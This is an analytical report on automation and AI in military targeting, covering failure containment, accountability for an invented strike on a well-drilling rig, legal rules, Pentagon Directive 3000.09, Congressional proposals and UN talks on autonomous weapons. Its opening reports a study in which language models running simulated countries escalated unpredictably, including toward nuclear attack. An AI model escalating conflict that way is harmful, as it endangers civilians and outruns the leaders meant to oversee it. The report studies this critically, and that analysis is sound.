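In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with no human players. In each game, a single language model ran eight imaginary countries, choosing their actions from a list that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even when the game began without a conflict. These models are now several generations old. The game also went turn by turn, with no clock, so it tested the models' choices but provides little evidence about whether leaders could keep up with them.

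Nobody has publicly confirmed a wartime case in which opposing automated systems escalated a clash on their own faster than leaders could react. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Kuwaiti case, one side mistakenly fired on aircraft that did not fire back. Secrecy could hide a small exchange, especially in cyberspace, but for now the evidence for this danger comes from theory, games and the behaviour of markets.

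### Slowing failures down

Staged testing gives new software to a few units before the rest. Suppose an update has a fault that appears on average once in 100 hours of use. One ship running it for a day has about a 21 per cent chance of finding the fault, while ten ships have about a 91 per cent chance. CrowdStrike's fault crashed machines almost at once, so even a small first group would have exposed it. But during a staged rollout, the fleet runs two versions that have to work together, as Knight Capital's servers did. Testers therefore need to test the two versions together as well as the new one alone, and rehearse going back to the old one.

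A rate limit caps how much a system can do before a person must approve more. For example, software might launch against one aircraft and then need an officer to identify the next one separately. If one pilot did fire all three missiles over Kuwait, a similar rule for crews might have saved two jets. The same cap would be dangerous against ballistic missiles, because an enemy could send more of them than the system is allowed to engage. It makes sense to set the limit by type of target, strictly for aircraft and loosely for missiles on course for a city. But the limit then depends on the system classifying targets correctly. In 2003 a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as a missile, and a loose limit for missiles would have allowed the shot.

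Automatic pauses worked in the futures market because everyone had to stop. A force that pauses alone lets its enemy fire without being fired on. It can still pause its attacks while leaving its defences running, for instance when its losses or rate of fire rise far above what the commander planned. Rivals could also agree on rules for when their uncrewed vehicles meet. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on rules for their warships at sea. Such rules could cover how close a drone boat may come and how it signals that it is under automatic control. Each side could observe how the other's vehicles behave without reading their code, but it could not verify what the code would do in a new situation.

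Separation keeps a fault in one system from reaching others. A ship might keep a self-defence mode that works from its own radar if the data layer fails, or a division might isolate its firing software from its supply software. This loosens the coupling that worried Perrow. But separating information too much contributed to the Black Hawk deaths, since the two services used different codes, frequencies and plans. Designers can limit what each system controls while still letting systems share information. A faulty supply program should never be able to launch a weapon, while a track marked friendly by any unit should reach every unit that might fire on it. The receiving crew would still need to see who marked it and when, because a wrong "friendly" label would spread just as widely.

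## Who answers for a decision spread across a network

Investigators can use a record of who labelled a track, and when, to work out where a mistake entered the network. They may still not know whom to hold responsible, because everyone who handled the track may have followed the rules.

### One strike, six contributors

Suppose the truck under the trees was a rig for drilling water wells. With its mast folded along its back, it looked like a missile launcher from above. The destroyer's missile killed the three people working on it.

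The drone's crew had filmed people carrying pipes, but the report form had space only for the vehicle type and the number of people. A month earlier, a data manager had loaded an aid agency's list of drilling sites into the common data layer. The list gave positions only to within two kilometres, so the data rules placed it on a background map that triggered no alerts. The software supplier's model had passed all its contract tests, none of which included a drilling rig.

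An analyst confirmed the "launcher" label because the outline matched and an earlier report had placed a launcher in the district. The approving officer saw a confirmed launcher that might drive off in ten minutes, and assumed the three people were its crew. The destroyer's weapon crew checked that the order was genuine and that the coordinates were not on the no-strike list of protected sites.

| Contributor | Knew | Could change | Could decide | Can be held to |
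|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crew | Three people were carrying pipes | How long to film, and what to add by radio | What to report | An accurate report |
| Data manager | A rig was working somewhere in the area | How the list appeared on the map | Which entries triggered alerts, within the rules | Keeping data to the set standard |
| Software supplier | Which vehicles the tests included | The next version of the model | Nothing about this attack | Meeting the contract |
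| Analyst | The outline matched a launcher | The label | Whether to confirm it | Following the confirmation procedure |
| Approving officer | What the screen showed | Whether the attack went ahead | Whether to attack | A reasonable decision on that information |
| Weapon crew | The coordinates and the order | Whether and when to launch | Whether the order was valid | Carrying out valid orders safely |

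Each contributor met the standard in the last column, and the force still killed three well-drillers. It had enough information to avoid this, since anyone who saw the pipes and the list together would probably have thought of a drilling rig. But nobody saw both, and no procedure required anyone to compare them.

If a clerk needs two minutes to check a proposed target against the background map, two people could check 400 targets a day, since the work would take 800 minutes, or a little over 13 hours. The commander who approved the report form, the alert rules and the test requirements could have ordered this check, and so had a better chance of preventing the deaths than anyone in the table.

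### Control over each attack

The campaign for meaningful human control initially focused on the last person in the chain of decisions. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out an influential version of the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. In their version, the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its users must have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. People must also be able to act in time, and someone must be accountable. They apply these conditions to each individual attack, so a commander could not satisfy them by approving a week of strikes in advance.

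Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in 2020 that a human should catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, be someone the law can hold accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. They would require close human control by default and allow looser control only for uses that states had agreed on, such as defence against incoming missiles.

This approach fits the law, because the main rules on protecting civilians apply to each attack separately. It also gives the families of the dead the name of someone responsible. But in the drilling-rig strike that person would be the approving officer, who had no way of knowing about the pipes. Roff and Moyes could rightly reply that an officer without accurate information was not in meaningful control. Its accuracy, however, depended on the data manager, the analyst and the drone crew, so a standard for the final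 decision cannot work without standards for their decisions.

### Control through the whole process

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces exercise control through the whole targeting process, and that a debate about the last operator leaves out most of it. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud cannot see the target and relies on the people who chose it, estimated the harm to civilians and matched a weapon to it. Other writers have since extended Ekelhof's idea to a system's whole life, from research to retirement, so it also covers the software supplier.

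Ekelhof's account of how forces work is far more accurate than the picture of one person and one weapon. It also directs attention to the commander who designed the process. But if control is spread across the whole process, it is hard to show that it was missing. People took part at every stage of the drilling-rig strike, so the force could claim to have had human control throughout. To serve as a standard, the account needs a test of whether the separate contributions add up to knowledge of the target.

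### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered such a test in 2018, with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

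The drilling-rig strike fails both parts of the test. The commander wanted to destroy launchers and spare civilians, but the software sorted vehicles by outline, and the people around it did not make up for this. The officer who knew of the attack did not know the model's limits, and the supplier, who understood them, knew nothing of the attack. The test therefore explains how control can be absent even when a person has approved the strike and everyone has obeyed the rules.

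It leaves open whose reasons count when people disagree. A commander may accept a risk to villagers that the villagers would not. A force could also formally satisfy tracing by briefing a junior officer on the software and having them sign a form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's front end absorbs a crash.

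### Agency shared with machines

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), Bode (2025) questions whether people and software can be separated as neatly as in the accounts above, which all treat software as something people use. She argues that in a targeting cell, agency, meaning the capacity to make choices and act, arises from the interaction between people and software. An analyst judges an image differently if it is already marked "launcher", and the software's output depends in turn on the choices of whoever labelled its training images. Working practices affect how much of the decision is left to people and how much to the machine.

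Bode criticises a common military assumption that planners can list what people and machines each do well, then divide the work accordingly. Such lists leave out the weaknesses that come from combining the two, such as the difficulty of staying alert while a machine does the work. The mammogram experiment with radiologists supports her criticism.

Distributed agency is less helpful as a guide to who should answer for a decision. A court cannot punish an interaction between people and machines, and an officer could use the idea as an excuse. Bode does not argue that machines should take the blame, and she treats the legal consequences as a serious problem. Her account is most useful for explaining why a force should not count the software's output and the analyst's view as two independent judgements.

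### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose dropping control as the standard for advanced military systems. They think that standard assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail. Under their alternative, a human would direct machines as a commander directs subordinates under mission command, by setting the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which gives the commander overall responsibility, authority and accountability, while control concerns the execution of orders.

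Commanders already answer for soldiers they cannot see. The proposal extends that duty to systems they cannot control in detail, such as a swarm of 100 drones or a boat that has lost its communications link. It also keeps responsibility with someone who can change the process, which the junior officer at the approval desk cannot do.

But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and use their own judgement when circumstances change. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant told to destroy launchers might see the pipes and hold fire, whereas the invented software had no category for pipes. A lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order, and can be tried for obeying one. Without these safeguards, a commander has to check more beforehand than mission command normally requires.

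Tracing is probably the most useful of these ideas for someone writing procedures, because a force can test it before an attack. The force can ask which commander understands what the identification model was tested on, knows which data trigger alerts, and accepts responsibility for using the model and data together. If nobody can name such a commander, the process is not ready. The commander also needs the power to change the process, because accepting responsibility without it only creates another crumple zone.

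### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of armed conflict does not directly address human control of a network, but it sets three basic rules for an attack. Many of the details come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts the basic rules.

**Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objects. The missile hit a drilling rig, which the force had no right to target because it was a civilian object.

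**Proportionality** forbids an attack if planners expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. The officer, relying on false information, expected no civilian deaths, so the attack passed this test.

The rule of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This rule applies to several people in a network, because one person may plan an attack and another may decide on it.

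Judges assess such decisions on the information available at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered the destruction of much of northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to follow his retreat. They did not, but in 1948 a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary. An officer who sees a launcher marked as confirmed on the screen has a similar defence.

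Whether the drilling-rig strike was unlawful therefore depends largely on whose precautions the court examines. The officer, with a few minutes and a confirmed label, may have done everything feasible, but the armed force as a whole had not, since two clerks could have exposed the mistake by making the comparison. When Britain joined the protocol, it stated that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. This limit is fair to the weapon crew, but it should not excuse the commander who designed the process.

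Two inquiries give some support for looking at the wider organisation. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. UN investigators took a similar approach to the school in Minab when they asked whether the United States had done everything feasible to verify the target.

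### Crimes and commanders

Breaking one of these rules is not always a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. None of the six contributors meant to kill well-drillers or knowingly ignored a serious risk of doing so.

In October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces there, said the crew had taken off without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and that the aircraft's electronic links then failed. The target coordinates led the crew to an open field, so they chose the nearby building that best matched a spoken description. A minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. The staff there had the no-strike list but did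 not notice that the location was on it.

The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. Its investigators found that some of them had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Unlike the contributors in the invented strike, the people disciplined had broken rules, but no single person's mistake accounted for the result. The failures were spread across the aircraft, its equipment and the headquarters.

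Command responsibility lets a court convict a commander for crimes by subordinates. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, it would probably not apply to the commander in the drilling-rig case, however badly designed the process was. It would apply more easily if staff had knowingly sent unverified targets through the system for months and the commander had ignored reports of it.

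Distance can also protect a commander from liability. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops he had sent abroad. A commander with live video and a working network would find that argument harder to make. The network may therefore increase a commander's legal exposure while reducing each subordinate's part in the decision.

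### States and suppliers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can identify the individual at fault. This rule therefore suits decisions spread across a network. The state held both the aid agency's list and the drone video, and it cannot excuse itself because they were in different offices. It may also be responsible for a contractor acting on its instructions. However, lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake over a target breaches the rule of distinction, so the case might depend on the duty of precaution.

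After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the committee reviewing NATO's campaign thought the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims. These payments, which no court had ordered, were the broadest form of accountability in this case.

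States often pay without accepting legal fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, while denying liability. Four years earlier, a US appeals court had dismissed a suit by some of the families against the government and several companies that helped build the Aegis system. The court held that US law did not allow them to sue over combat activities in time of war.

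The drilling-rig families would face the same obstacle if they sued the software supplier in an American court. The government could still enforce its contract, but the supplier had met the terms. If the contract had required the supplier to disclose which common civilian vehicles the tests had left out, the supplier would have been accountable for disclosing them, and the disclosure would have warned the analyst.

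Every form of accountability depends on records. If the network does not log who saw the drone video or who set the alert rules, as the early version of NGC2 did not, investigators will mostly identify the officer who approved the attack, because that decision is the easiest to trace.

### Whether legal review reaches a software update

Armed forces can catch some problems before anyone uses a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States requires legal reviews under its own policy. A review of the destroyer's missile would have covered its accuracy and warhead, but perhaps not software that the force bought years later to choose targets.

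It is unclear whether a data service counts as a "means or method of warfare". Arguably it does, because connecting the service changes which objects the force attacks and how. But maps, radios and weather forecasts also influence attacks, and lawyers cannot review them all. In addition, lawyers reviewing the missile assess whether people can use it lawfully, not whether every future target will be correct.

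The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. That gives a reasonable starting point for updates:

| Change | Effect on what the force may attack | Case for a new legal review |
|---|---|---|
| A fix that stops the display from crashing | None | Weak |
| A new model that labels vehicles | It may mistake different civilian vehicles for launchers | Strong if errors change materially |
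| A link that lets a gun fire on another service's tracks | It can fire at objects its own sensor never detected | Strong, although the gun itself is unchanged |

A full legal review of every version would be hard to sustain. If an application gets an update every two weeks and each review takes ten days, lawyers would spend 260 days a year on that application. A sensible rule would reserve legal review for updates that change the targets, the surroundings or the errors that users should expect, and leave the rest to technical testing. Somebody independent of the supplier would have to decide which updates need legal review.

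The Pentagon is trying to speed up some reviews. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. As first released, the memo exempted non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. It also barred the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change created new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

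The exemption makes sense for a sensor that only warns people. If the sensor also feeds data to an automatic gun, its errors can determine what the gun shoots, so reviewers should treat the connection as a material change. The memo also requires a signed explanation whenever an official refuses a request. That should reduce pointless delays, but an unsure official may find it easier to approve.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

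Pentagon Directive 3000.09 confines a weapon's attack to the intended time and area. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The policy does not require manual control of the weapon, so people can exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide where, when and why to use it.

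That flexibility is useful for a ship under missile attack, but it also makes a breach hard to prove, because the directive sets no minimum for the information or time that the person making the judgment must have. An officer with four minutes and an outdated record might or might not meet the requirement.

The directive probably does not cover most software that recommends targets. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and an application such as Maven does not fire weapons. It treats finding and ranking targets as functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may have, provided an operator selects the target. The directive applies to a recommendation program built into a launcher, but it may not apply if the same program runs at a headquarters and serves many launchers. A lawyer could argue that it still applies, because the US military's definition of a weapon system includes related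 equipment and services. Even if it did, a system in which an operator selects every target would normally avoid the senior review that autonomous weapons require.

Officials agree that the policy is out of date, though not necessarily for this reason. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The Pentagon's Emil Michael replied that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats and lessons from Iran, and expected the policy to change more often.

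President Trump's national security memo of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared in news coverage by early December. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine that year without announcing it.

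That revision, approved in April, describes a future shift from a human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, republishing Bloomberg. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both statements can be true, since the official describes the present and the doctrine a possible future. But the word "critical" leaves room to treat labelling a truck as a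 lesser decision.

### What Congress has proposed

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence authorisation act that would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add detail to it. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

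The record-keeping rule could do more for accountability than the phrase about judgement. In the drilling-rig case, investigators could use the records to see that the model had matched only the outline. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it may apply to recommendation software that the directive does not cover. However, the Pentagon's testing office would have to check the systems just as the administration was proposing to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

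The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Senator Mark Kelly promoted this wording to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The phrase rules out blaming the machine but does not specify which commander or operator should answer when several have each made part of the decision.

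None of this had become law by early December. The Senate failed to open debate on its version of the bill on 14 July, and the House passed its version, with a programme for reporting AI incidents, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support remained uncertain in December.

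If the bill fails, the AI provisions may well return. They largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### The UN talks

States are developing international rules more slowly. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026, they agreed that a group of government experts should develop an international instrument within two years. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Supporters of a treaty had wanted a mandate to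 negotiate binding rules immediately.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because states have agreed to write something after more than a decade of talks, but any one of them can still block the result or insist that it be voluntary.

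About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution probably drew more support because a state can support an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

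Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. Diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that Russia's objections to procedural rules led to some formal sessions in Geneva being cancelled. The United States also opposed a treaty, although in 2021 it had offered to support a non-binding text clarifying what the law requires, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

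In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but defined them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon would have to operate without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Hepworth and colleagues call these criteria technologically and logically implausible. No sensible commander would want a weapon that nobody could stop, so a ban on those terms would restrict China little.

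European states differ over how to regulate autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing immediate negotiations on a binding instrument. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries had suggested banning weapons that cannot comply with the law and limiting the others. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of these weapons than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

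Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus process and write one among themselves, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, though it reduced the use of mines elsewhere. A similar treaty might influence exports and public opinion, but it would not bind the countries building the largest battle networks.

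The draft text from the experts' 2025 meetings partly covers connected systems. It describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. A radar on one ship, a program on land and a launcher on another ship could together meet that description. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could also apply to stages before the final approval.

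The draft would probably not cover software that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval, however little the officer knew. The experts could still change this before 2028, for instance by setting standards for the information on which an approval is based. As it stands, the draft would not cover the drilling-rig strike, because an officer approved the strike.
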